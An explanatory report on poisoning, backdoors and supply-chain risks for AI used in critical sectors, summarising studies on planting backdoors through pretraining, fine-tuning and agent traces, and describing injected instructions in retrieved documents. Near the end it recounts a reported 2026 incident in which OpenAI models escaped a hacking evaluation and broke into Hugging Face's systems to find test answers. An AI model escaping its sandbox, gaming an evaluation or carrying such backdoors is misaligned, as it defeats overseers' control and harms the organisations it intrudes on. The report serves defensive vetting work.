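# Data supply-chain and model-integrity risks in AI systems used in energy, finance, government and healthcare

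## What an AI system is made of and how its integrity can fail

The supply chain of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is all the people, organisations, data, software and machines used to build and run it. Few banks, hospitals, grid operators or public agencies control all of it. Most buy access to a model that another company runs, download one that somebody else trained, or train their own with data and software from outside. In each case they are the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, and they depend on the integrity of parts they did not make. Data or a model has integrity if it is what it is supposed to be and nobody has altered it without authority.

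A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures how far its answers are from the right ones, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. The result is a long list of numbers, and a person cannot tell what the model will do by reading them.

Predictive models return a label or a quantity, such as whether a card payment looks fraudulent or how much electricity a city will need tomorrow. Generative models produce text or images. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) observed that predictive systems still dominated most industrial applications. However, generative models have a longer supply chain, and its steps are easier to see.

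### From raw data to a working system

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published nearly every step of their work. They started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Filtering for spam, length, repetition and language left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The developers added academic papers, computer code and a few other sources, and repeated the better material several times. The final mix contained about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 76% of them from web pages. This was too much for any staff to read, so automatic classifiers chose the material. The people who wrote the web pages had no connection with the project.

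Pretraining is the first, large training run on general data, in which a language model learns to predict the next token. For the larger Olmo 3 model, it took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised processors. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller dataset for a particular use. This model's fine-tuning took about nine days and used example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems whose solutions a program could check. Renting the processors for both stages at $2 per processor-hour would cost about $2.75 million. A deployer can fine-tune the model again, as a hospital might on its own discharge letters.

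During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which others can share and train further. Converting a model into a file is called serialisation, and some file formats can hold executable code alongside the weights. Developers then upload the files to a public sharing platform such as Hugging Face, or the provider keeps them on its own machines and customers use the model over a network.

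Deployment adds a layer that the model's developer may never see. The deployer writes standing instructions, connects the model to databases and decides who acts on its output. Often the deployer also adds retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents when a user asks a question and gives the model the best matches along with the question. NIST gives the example of a financial assistant that uses a company's results announcements to answer questions about its income. Retrieved documents don't change the model's weights, so testing the model before deployment doesn't cover them. They can still do harm, because a language model receives instructions and data in one stream, as NIST points out, and a sentence planted in a document can work as a command. In an agent, a system in which the model operates tools and receives the results, the model can use those tools to carry out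 the command. In April 2026, the US National Security Agency joined Australian and other agencies in issuing separate guidance on agents (NSA, 2026).

### The six components

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, published by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and partner agencies, divides an AI system into six components: data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. It also lists questions for deployers to ask their vendors. The partner agencies are from Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance expands the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), published that October. The NSA posted the expanded edition on 13 March 2026, though its copyright date is 2025.

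The agencies ask where the data came from, how the vendor checks its quality and how it rules out tampering. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or changing training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The agencies list it alongside low-quality data, which they note is not an intentional attack. For models, they ask how the vendor verifies a saved file and how it knows that nobody has maliciously modified the model. They are partly concerned about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular input, the trigger, is present.

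Software includes the libraries and tools around the model. In 2024 an attacker compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it also installed a cryptocurrency miner. Most infrastructure and hardware risks are the same as in any data centre, although specialised AI processors add their own drivers and firmware. Third-party services range from rented storage to a complete AI system managed by another organisation. The agencies worry about unclear responsibility for these services as well as weak security, and they advise settling both in the contract, with audit rights, continuity requirements and limits on the vendor's use of the deployer's data for training. They also want organisations to keep an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a structured list of the models, datasets, software and suppliers that make up a system.

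This guidance is useful as a checklist but provides poor evidence of how often the problems it lists occur. In its October text, the Australian Signals Directorate reported that around 25% of organisations had fallen victim to data poisoning. The same sentence in the joint edition refers only to "several organisations", so the earlier figure is too unreliable to use in a risk assessment.

Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, breaks AI systems down differently. He counts seven components on the data side alone, including testing data, model architectures and the interfaces through which data enters and leaves a model, and compares them with established security standards. Many of the risks have familiar remedies in access control, monitoring and encryption, but poisoning and backdoors do not. An existing security team can therefore take on much of the work, but encrypting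 a poisoned dataset does not remove the poisoned data.

### Data, weights and code

A fault in an AI system can be in the training data, the weights or the code around them. NIST similarly distinguishes attackers by whether they control the data, the model or the source code. A list of suppliers does not show which part has the fault, and a check that works on one part can be useless on another.

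If someone mislabelled some of the training images for a hospital model that sorts chest X-rays by urgency, on purpose or through carelessness, training would proceed normally and the weights would be wrong, but the model file would still be authentic. Its hash, a short value that is computed from a file and changes if any part of the file changes, would match the one the developer published. Its digital signature, a cryptographic proof that a named party issued the file and that it has not changed since, would also be valid. NCSC-NZ and the other agencies note that, for datasets, such methods compare a copy with its source and miss whatever happened before publication.

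If the images were sound but someone with access to the checkpoint altered the weights or trained them a little further, an audit of the training data would not detect the change. Checking the hash would reveal it immediately, as long as the hospital got the hash from the original developer and not from whoever supplied the altered file.

Even if the data and weights are sound, there may be a problem in the code. It may be in a library, a script that resizes the images, or instructions inside the model file that run when the hospital loads it. The attacker may want control of the machine, which need not have anything to do with X-rays. Malware scanners help, but attackers can split malicious code into segments and hide them among the weights, which antivirus software does not usually scan.

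NSA (2025) and five partner agencies warned that inaccurate training data can damage both the model trained on it and later models built on that model. A deployer that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own clean data may still inherit the original's faults. To trace them, it needs provenance, the record of where data or a model came from and what people have done to it.

### Compromise and degradation

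Security specialists distinguish integrity from confidentiality and availability. If an outsider could extract patients' images from the X-ray model, that would be a breach of confidentiality (NIST classifies this under privacy). An outage would be a loss of availability. A failure of integrity, such as the model putting urgent scans at the bottom of the queue, is harder to notice because the service still runs and the records stay private.

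NIST's definition of an integrity violation covers only deliberate interference. A deployer has to deal with wrong answers whatever their cause, so it needs two terms. Compromise is deliberate tampering with a component, and degradation is when the system gets worse without anyone intending it. Drift is a form of degradation in which the data a model receives, or the relation between that data and the right answer, changes over time.

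Faulty software can also compromise an AI system's integrity. In August and early September 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's hosted model, received worse answers on and off. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the problem to three infrastructure bugs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) relayed comments on how hard it is to run one service across three hardware platforms. The first complaints looked much like normal variation in user feedback, and Anthropic opened its investigation only in late August. If the provider could not recognize the problem for most of a month, customers who saw only the answers were even less able to do so.

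The speed of a change may help an investigator decide where to look first, but it should not be relied on to tell drift from an attack. The NSA and its partners offered the rule of thumb that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attacker. However, their own list of causes of drift includes a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which can happen between one record and the next. A backdoor may also produce no visible change until its trigger arrives.

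The right repair depends on the cause of the failure. A degraded model may need only recent data or a software fix. After a compromise, retraining on the same dataset could reintroduce the fault, and everything else from the same source becomes suspect.

### Three ways of obtaining a model

A hosted model runs on the provider's machines, and the deployer reaches it over a network and receives little more than text. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a way to audit such services because customers cannot see which model is actually running or how it runs. If a provider sent one request in ten to a cheaper model, no single answer would reveal it, but statistics over many answers can. With *API-TAIL* (2026), an auditor sends 200 requests, for less than 16 US cents in charges. In 13 of 16 trial settings, the test had at least a 69% chance of catching a substitution of that size. Such tests can help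 detect a substituted model, but they cannot show what went into a model's training.

The deployer relies on disclosure for this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found an average of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The drop may partly reflect the new indicators and newly added companies in the 2025 edition. The differences between companies are more useful to a buyer than the average. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and companies that sell mainly to businesses scored higher than the rest.

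A deployer can download an open-weight model's weights and run the model on its own machines. It can scan the files, keep one version fixed and test it for as long as it likes, but it rarely gets a full record of how the model was trained. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked 41 releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases met an average of 5.2 criteria. Of these, 23 stated the size of the training data, but none provided the training code or enough information to replicate the data. The 14 open-source releases averaged 16.1, partly because access to code and data helped determine which group a release belonged to. Between successive releases in the same family, scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons and rose in six, so a deployer that upgrades needs to check the documentation again and may find less of it.

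Olmo 3 belongs to the open-source group. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) also offers every training dataset for download. This access makes searches and spot checks possible, which is a real gain, but it does not mean that anyone has inspected the trillions of tokens.

Training a model in-house still leaves an organization dependent on outside suppliers. Ettinger and colleagues trained their own model, but they used Google's Gemma models to filter out documents containing personal information, and their training data included reasoning examples from Gemini and other outside models. A small predictive model involves much less dependence. A bank that trains a credit model on its own loan records can examine nearly everything that goes into it, and mainly has to trust its software libraries, its hardware and the accuracy of those records.

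| How the deployer obtains the model | What it can inspect | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Answers to its own tests; the contract and the provider's published documents; its own instructions, retrieved documents and logs | Training data, weights and serving software; that the named model gives every answer; the provider's security and suppliers |
| Downloaded open-weight model | The files, with their hashes and any signatures; the weights and the code that loads them; behaviour under any test, on a version that stays fixed | Most of the training data and how the developer processed it; the absence of a backdoor that the tests do not trigger |
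| Model trained in-house | Its own data and labels, training code, logs and every checkpoint | Outside datasets and any outside model it used; libraries, processors and firmware; rented computing services |

Many deployers combine these routes, for instance by fine-tuning an open-weight model on private records. They then know very little about the model's initial training, although they know the fine-tuning stage well.

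Deployers need assurance about what they cannot inspect. Assurance is evidence, which others can check, that a system is fit for a stated use. The NSA and its partners recommend that developers of foundation models, the large general models on which others build, certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this certification, because a developer who never checked the data could truthfully sign it.

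### What is different in critical sectors

A wrong output in a hospital can injure someone, whereas a bad recommendation from a shopping site loses a sale. The NSA and its partners single out healthcare as a field where staff need to catch drift before it affects patients. In energy and finance, the damage can also spread to institutions that never used the model, because power grids are connected and banks owe one another money.

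Control systems, scanners and core banking software in these sectors can outlast several generations of AI models, and a model attached to them has to read data in formats set years ago. When a provider withdraws a hosted model, the deployer may have to test the replacement against systems that it cannot easily change or take offline.

Many users also depend on the same few suppliers. NIST describes a wide range of applications built on a small number of foundation models, so that a weakness in one model can affect every product that uses it. Sherman raises the same concern about suppliers of key data. Concentration has advantages, since a large provider can usually afford better security than a small hospital and can repair a fault for every customer at once. But two hospitals may choose different vendors as a precaution and still get products built on the same model. A deployer that relies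 on using different vendors for protection has to ask each one which foundation model its product uses.

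## How poisoned training data changes a model

Training adjusts a model's weights to fit a poisoned example just as it does for any other. Suppose a bank is training a model to sort customers' emails, and someone has added a hundred messages that all contain the same odd reference number and carry the label "no action needed", although many are complaints. The model can most easily fit those hundred messages by linking the number to the label. No genuine email contains the number, so the rest of the data doesn't correct that link.

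The bank then tests the model on emails it kept out of training. None of these contains the number either, so the model scores as well as a clean one would. A test ten times as large would give the same result. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a language model with 6.9 billion weights and ran eight standard benchmarks on it. Every score was within one percentage point of the original model's.

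### Three kinds of poisoning

Some poisoning simply makes a model worse. A saboteur might mislabel a bank's fraud records at random until the model trained on them is useless. This takes a great many bad records because large models cope well with random errors, as *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out. An ordinary accuracy test will show the damage.

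Poisoning can also target a model's behaviour on a single subject. For example, an attacker may want the model to favour one manufacturer's products or repeat a false claim about a drug. General benchmarks probably won't cover the subject, but anyone who asks the model about it and knows the right answer can see the fault. In a post for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee considers systematic political bias relatively easy to detect for this reason.

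A backdoor is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when the trigger is present. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that repair security flaws correctly in any project but add one extra line (harmless in this demonstration) when the code belongs to the Linux kernel. The models recognise the kernel from its file paths and coding style, so a defender has no unusual trigger word to search for. With triggers like this, a backdoor differs little from poisoning aimed at one subject.

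### The 250-document experiment

Earlier research on poisoned pretraining data usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. Souly and colleagues tested whether the share was what mattered. They trained 72 language models from scratch in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a training budget, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times.

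The attack was meant to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. Each poisoned document opened with a short piece of real text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team measured the gibberish using perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model tested, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

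The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens in the largest model's dataset. In the smallest model's dataset, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens, a share about 22 times as large.

A series of experiments that required less compute used the 6.9-billion-parameter model and a trigger that made it switch from English to German. The team varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples largely determined the result. They needed more examples when they put many in the same training step. They tentatively suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to its weights. That would help explain why clean text dilutes the poison so little, since training on each poisoned document still adjusts the weights and training on documents without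 the trigger does little to reverse the adjustment. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. They repeated the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. In an equation fitted to the fine-tuning results, the required number grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, but the team warns that slightly different data could have produced a different equation.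 Training settings mattered more. Lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

Fine-tuning on this material damaged the Llama model's general abilities, but the poisoned version lost less. On a set of easy science questions, the original scored 95%, a version fine-tuned without poison 50%, and the poisoned version 75%. A buyer choosing between the two fine-tuned models by these scores would have picked the one with the backdoor. Each test had only 100 questions, and the authors suspect that the poisoned model did better because its dataset was more varied.

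The study did not establish that backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a language model into a commercial assistant, and its appendix suggests that simple ones may not. About 100 corrective examples cut the success rate of the GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor to below 30%, and similar training brought the 6.9-billion-parameter model's rate close to zero. Those examples targeted the planted behaviour directly, by answering German questions in English. A developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor would find it harder to choose such examples. The study also tested only a narrow set of behaviours and leaves open whether more complicated ones need more data. Its experiments were smaller than the training runs of current models. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens are more than 20 times the largest dataset in the study.

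### Why a count matters more than a percentage

Because an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, 250, rather than a fixed share of the training data, a larger dataset does not protect a large model. If poisoning took 0.1% of the data, an attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, and more for any larger dataset. A bigger corpus also draws on more websites, which gives the attacker more places to put the 250 documents.

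Reading a random sample of the corpus is very unlikely to turn up so few poisoned documents. If 250 of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion deduplicated documents were poisoned and staff read 10,000 at random, their chance of seeing at least one would be about 1 in 3,900. Spot checks are much more useful on a small fine-tuning set. If 100 of 4,000 examples were poisoned, a random sample of 100 would contain two or three on average, though the reader would still have to recognise them.

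Anthropic, which took part in the study, argued that getting a chosen page into a corpus is a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents they need. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

### How outsiders get data into a corpus

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could cheaply and with certainty place data in some well-known datasets. Many image datasets were lists of web addresses with captions. Anyone training on one had to download the images from the original websites, perhaps years after the list's makers had looked at them. By then, some domain names had expired, and an attacker could buy them and put different images at the same addresses. The team calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02%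 and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets studied. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed.

Their other attack depended on timing. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but dataset makers use copies of the whole site, which a program makes on a schedule. The program went through the articles in a documented order, so an attacker could predict to the minute when it would reach a particular page and edit the page just beforehand. The copy would still contain the edit after volunteers removed it from Wikipedia.

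Both weaknesses had simple remedies. If the dataset's maker publishes a hash of each image, the user's software can reject any image that has changed. Copying pages in random order, or waiting until moderators have had time to undo malicious changes, defeats the timed edit. The team warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted the integrity checks. The $60 figure is therefore a historical price and is unsuitable for a current risk assessment.

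Researchers have since turned to the open web, which supplies far more text than Wikipedia. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment under a web article would end up in training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid tampering with real websites, they replaced the comments in their own saved copies with poisoned text, then processed the pages much as Olmo 3's developers did. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters. Any given page therefore has about a 0.13% chance (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) of carrying a planted comment into the training data.

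At that rate, an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and think automated commenting could reach it. Their estimate favors the attacker because it assumes that anyone can post on every page with a comment section, while some sites require an account and moderators delete spam. Advertisements also put an outsider's words on other people's pages, but they are useless for poisoning because their content does not appear in the text that crawlers collect.

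To test how such comments would affect a model, the team trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included invented arguments for one company over a rival, using pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. The models came to prefer the company the attacker had chosen. Fine-tuning on clean data weakened the preference, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

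### From gibberish to harmful actions

An attacker can gain more by hijacking an agent that can run commands than by making a model produce gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used clean data to train each model as an agent, including worked examples and tasks with checkable results.

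The team tested two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear on that company's machines without further action by the attacker. The 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command on 92.7% of test prompts with the file path, compared with 10.5% with the rare characters. Both figures come from a lenient test, in which the agent had 32 attempts at each prompt and a single malicious command counted as a success for the attack. However, an attacker whose target serves many users could also wait through many attempts.

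Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Ordinary-looking documents that stated the planted rule as a fact worked far better than sample conversations that acted it out, which produced the command only 3.2% of the time with the file path. This makes the poison harder to filter out, because plain prose has no odd formatting to look for.

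The result also shows that the figure of 250 documents is a poor guide to more complicated backdoors. The 0.1% share in this experiment came to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, still ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the rare-character trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run, compared with 20% at the full dose. If the attacker relied on comments and the estimate from Graf and colleagues held, 2,500 documents would require about 1.9 million pages and 500,000 would require nearly 400 million. But Hu and colleagues did not try the smaller doses with the file-path trigger, which was much stronger and might have needed far fewer documents.

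The two 2026 studies found opposite effects of model size. In Hu and colleagues' study, backdoors survived clean training better in larger models. After that training, the file-path trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% at 1.7 billion. Graf and colleagues found that a preference between companies survived less well in larger models. One plausible reason is that a preference affects ordinary answers, where fine-tuning can correct it, while a backdoor stays inactive throughout clean training. Neither team tested this explanation or used a model close in size to the leading commercial ones.

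### Fine-tuning data and agents

An attacker who poisons web pages must wait and hope that a developer collects them for training, but a contractor who supplies fine-tuning data can put poisoned examples directly into the dataset. Fine-tuning data for agents often consists of traces, which are step-by-step records of an agent's inputs and actions. Developers commonly have a strong "teacher" model carry out tasks and then train a cheaper "student" model on its traces.

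In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of attacking this process, using a simulated customer-service desk and simulated websites. The planted behaviour was to send private information to an outside server.

In the most direct attack, a supplier slips poisoned traces into the dataset. In the customer-service test, adding 100 poisoned traces to about 4,000 clean ones was enough to make the agent leak data in 97% of tasks when the trigger was present. With 80, it leaked in about 1% of tasks, and with 40 it never leaked. In the website test, the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect was 225 among some 45,000, and 454 produced leaks in 99% of tasks. The poisoned agents did their normal tasks about as well as agents trained on clean data. Standard screening models caught fewer than one in ten of the poisoned traces. Natural-sounding triggers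 worked much better than random strings, which fits the later findings of Hu and colleagues.

Boisvert and colleagues also considered a developer who downloads a model that already has a backdoor and fine-tunes it on clean data. With up to 5,000 clean examples in the customer-service test, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time. On the websites, it worked every time. Souly and colleagues removed a fine-tuned backdoor almost completely by continuing training on 100,000 clean examples. The two results seem to conflict, but Boisvert and colleagues used far less clean data and had planted their backdoor very heavily, with poison making up a quarter or a half of the earlier training data. A hospital with a few thousand discharge letters is closer to their situation, so it should not expect its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

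In the third attack, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or in the output of a tool that the teacher uses, and never touches the dataset. The teacher follows the instructions, the developer's software records the trace, and the student learns to do the same. This training raised the success rate of hidden instructions against the student from 17% to 100% in the customer-service test and from 41% to 92% on the websites. Because the instructions themselves served as the trigger, the student became much more vulnerable to a known kind of attack rather than acquiring a wholly hidden habit. Still, a developer could end up with this problem without buying any data.

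These experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Many agents are then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results. Boisvert and colleagues expect a backdoor to survive this stage, because the agent still completes its tasks and earns the reward, but they did not test it. *Kerkoporta* (2026) studies this question in coding agents, using models of 4 and 9 billion parameters and attacks through both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data.

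Coding agents are an obvious target because they routinely run commands on a developer's computer. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 12 November 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead such agents to run an attacker's code or take other malicious actions. An attacker may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (10 November 2026) shows how someone could plant a backdoor in a capable agent model by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up the model.

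### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a related model on those numbers, it sometimes picked up the obsession, although the data contained no references to cats. They found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B.

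Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added values and leaves the original weights unchanged. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily check whether LoRA explains the GPT results. Even if the effect is limited to LoRA, it could still matter to many deployers, because LoRA takes little compute and is widely used.

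This experiment raises a practical problem for developers, who now routinely use data written by other models. If a trait can pass through text that never refers to it, reading the text will not reveal the trait. The deployer needs to know which model produced the data and what instructions it was given. The trait in this experiment, a liking for cats, is harmless, and the result does not show that number sequences can carry an elaborate backdoor.

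### Laboratory results and real cases

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues poisoned their own datasets, Graf and colleagues worked on saved web pages, and Boisvert and colleagues used simulated shops and websites. Their results are good evidence that these attacks can work once the poisoned data is in place, but they don't show much about how often anyone tries them. None of the four studies traces a failure at a real bank, hospital or public agency to poisoned training data. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

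The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that poisoning is rare. Banerjee points out that victims are reluctant to admit that someone has compromised their systems, and that attackers have no reason to publicize their attacks. Until a backdoor is triggered, the victim also has nothing to report.

It is also uncertain how far the experiments apply to the most serious attacks. Banerjee's list of threats includes what he calls secret loyalties, where a model serves someone else's interests in a sophisticated way. Every backdoor described above is much cruder. Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command, and they say they have not shown that an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, such as flaws tailored to each program that a coding agent edits. The gibberish experiment resembles a secret loyalty even less, so although it is good evidence that dilution does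 not protect a model, it is poor evidence of how hard it would be to create a secret loyalty.

News reports also use "poisoned" for software that has been tampered with, so deployers should check which kind of attack is meant. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reported a confirmed software attack that November. Two releases of a package for building agents contained code that stole login credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for GitHub's automation service. Checks on training data would not have found this code. Such an attack could still lead to poisoned training data, since stolen cloud credentials may open the storage where an organisation keeps its fine-tuning data, and altering a hundred examples there could be enough to change the model.

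## Vetting data before it is used for training

Deleting a poisoned example from a dataset is much easier than removing its effect from a trained model. The main official advice on vetting is *AI Data Security*, which the NSA released on 22 May 2025 with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers three areas of risk. The first, data supply chain risk, arises when an organisation takes in data that is already wrong or poisoned, or fails to protect it afterwards. The second, "maliciously modified data", includes deliberate tampering but also duplicates, missing metadata and statistical bias. The third, data drift, happens after deployment, so vetting can't prevent it.

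The agencies recommend ten practices but don't arrange them as a procedure. The ones most relevant to vetting cover reliable sources, provenance, hashes and digital signatures. Most of the others are ordinary data security, such as encryption, access control and secure deletion. In practice, a team has to decide which sources are acceptable, record provenance, fetch a fixed version of the data, verify its hash, quarantine it, scan and sample it, remove duplicates and outliers, approve the result, and lock the approved copy. Quarantine has to come before scanning because opening a file can be dangerous.

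### Choosing sources and recording provenance

The team should list the sources it will accept before anyone downloads data. A hospital might allow only its own records, a national registry and one university's published images. This list keeps out anonymous uploads and datasets that nobody maintains, but it does not help if an accepted source has been careless or an attacker has compromised it.

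For data collected from the open web, the agencies consider lists of trusted websites inadequate. They suggest relying on consensus instead, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites, but could do so with the automated commenting that Graf and colleagues studied. Consensus also can't be used to check a bank's loan records, because they exist in only one place.

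The provenance record should show where each batch of data came from, who collected and labelled it, what has changed since and, for synthetic data, which model generated it. The agencies recommend a signed, append-only ledger, where people can add entries but can't change old ones without detection. For photographs and other media, they also recommend content credentials, which are signed metadata about a file's origin and edits, but caution that these can't show whether the content is true.

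When somebody finds a bad batch of data, a provenance record helps them identify which models were trained on it. The record rarely reveals poisoned data by itself. A supplier can also lie in the record, and a signature proves only who made an entry, not that the entry is true.

### Fetching a fixed version and checking its hash

A team should download a numbered release or dated snapshot and keep the files, so that everyone trains on and examines the same data. If a dataset is only a list of web addresses, the team has to store the content it downloads from them.

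A frozen copy of a dataset can also preserve malicious edits. The agencies cite an estimate that edits timed just before Wikipedia's regular snapshots could poison as much as 6.5% of the site, and they advise using only snapshots that a trusted party has verified. A team without such a party could compare the snapshot with a later one and check the passages that volunteers have since removed.

The team's software then compares each file's hash with the one that the dataset's curator published and discards any file that doesn't match. The check catches damaged downloads, altered copies on other servers, and images that someone has replaced after buying an expired domain. It also rejects harmless changes, such as a photograph that a website has recompressed.

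As with model files, a matching hash does not rule out poisoning before publication, and the team should get the hash through a separate channel or check the curator's signature. Web-crawled data usually has no original version with a hash to compare against.

### Quarantining the data

New data should first go to an isolated machine that holds no passwords and cannot connect to the training storage or the internet. Quarantine limits what a hostile file can reach when software opens it, and an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed why that matters. It doesn't identify poisoned text, which is harmless until a model trains on it.

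Hugging Face automatically opens datasets that users upload so that others can browse and search them. Between 9 and 13 July, an intruder used this service to get into the company's internal systems. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the intruder as a combination of OpenAI models that had escaped their test environment during a hacking evaluation and were looking for the answers to it.

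The intruder exploited two weaknesses in the software that loaded datasets. One involved HDF5, a file format for scientific data that lets a file store its contents in another file. The intruder uploaded valid HDF5 files that pointed to files on Hugging Face's processing machine. The service read those files and returned their contents as part of the dataset, giving the intruder passwords, access tokens and the service's source code. The company's software checked web addresses against an approved list, which had blocked earlier attempts, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that the list did not cover local files.

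The other weakness was in how the service handled a dataset's configuration. The service used Jinja2, which fills in text templates and can evaluate expressions inside them. The intruder ran code on the service by putting an expression in the configuration.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) described both weaknesses as ways to run code. The company corrected this in a fuller account on 27 July, summarized in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The HDF5 files only read other files, so a malware scanner looking for executable code would have found nothing in them.

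From the processing machine, the intruder collected cloud credentials and moved into other systems. By late 11 July, it had a shared account to which someone had mistakenly given administrator rights over several internal clusters. It also gained permission to change source code and submitted a proposed change to test the build system. It read an internal database and records of users' searches, but the only customer content it accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain hacking challenges and their solutions.

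Hugging Face found no tampering with other public models or datasets, and no unauthorised changes to its code. Its published software packages matched their expected hashes. These findings are reassuring for anyone who downloaded a model that week, but they come from the company's own investigation. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the absence of an unauthorised package does not mean the intruder had no write access. A deployer that wants more certainty could compare its files with copies it downloaded before 9 July.

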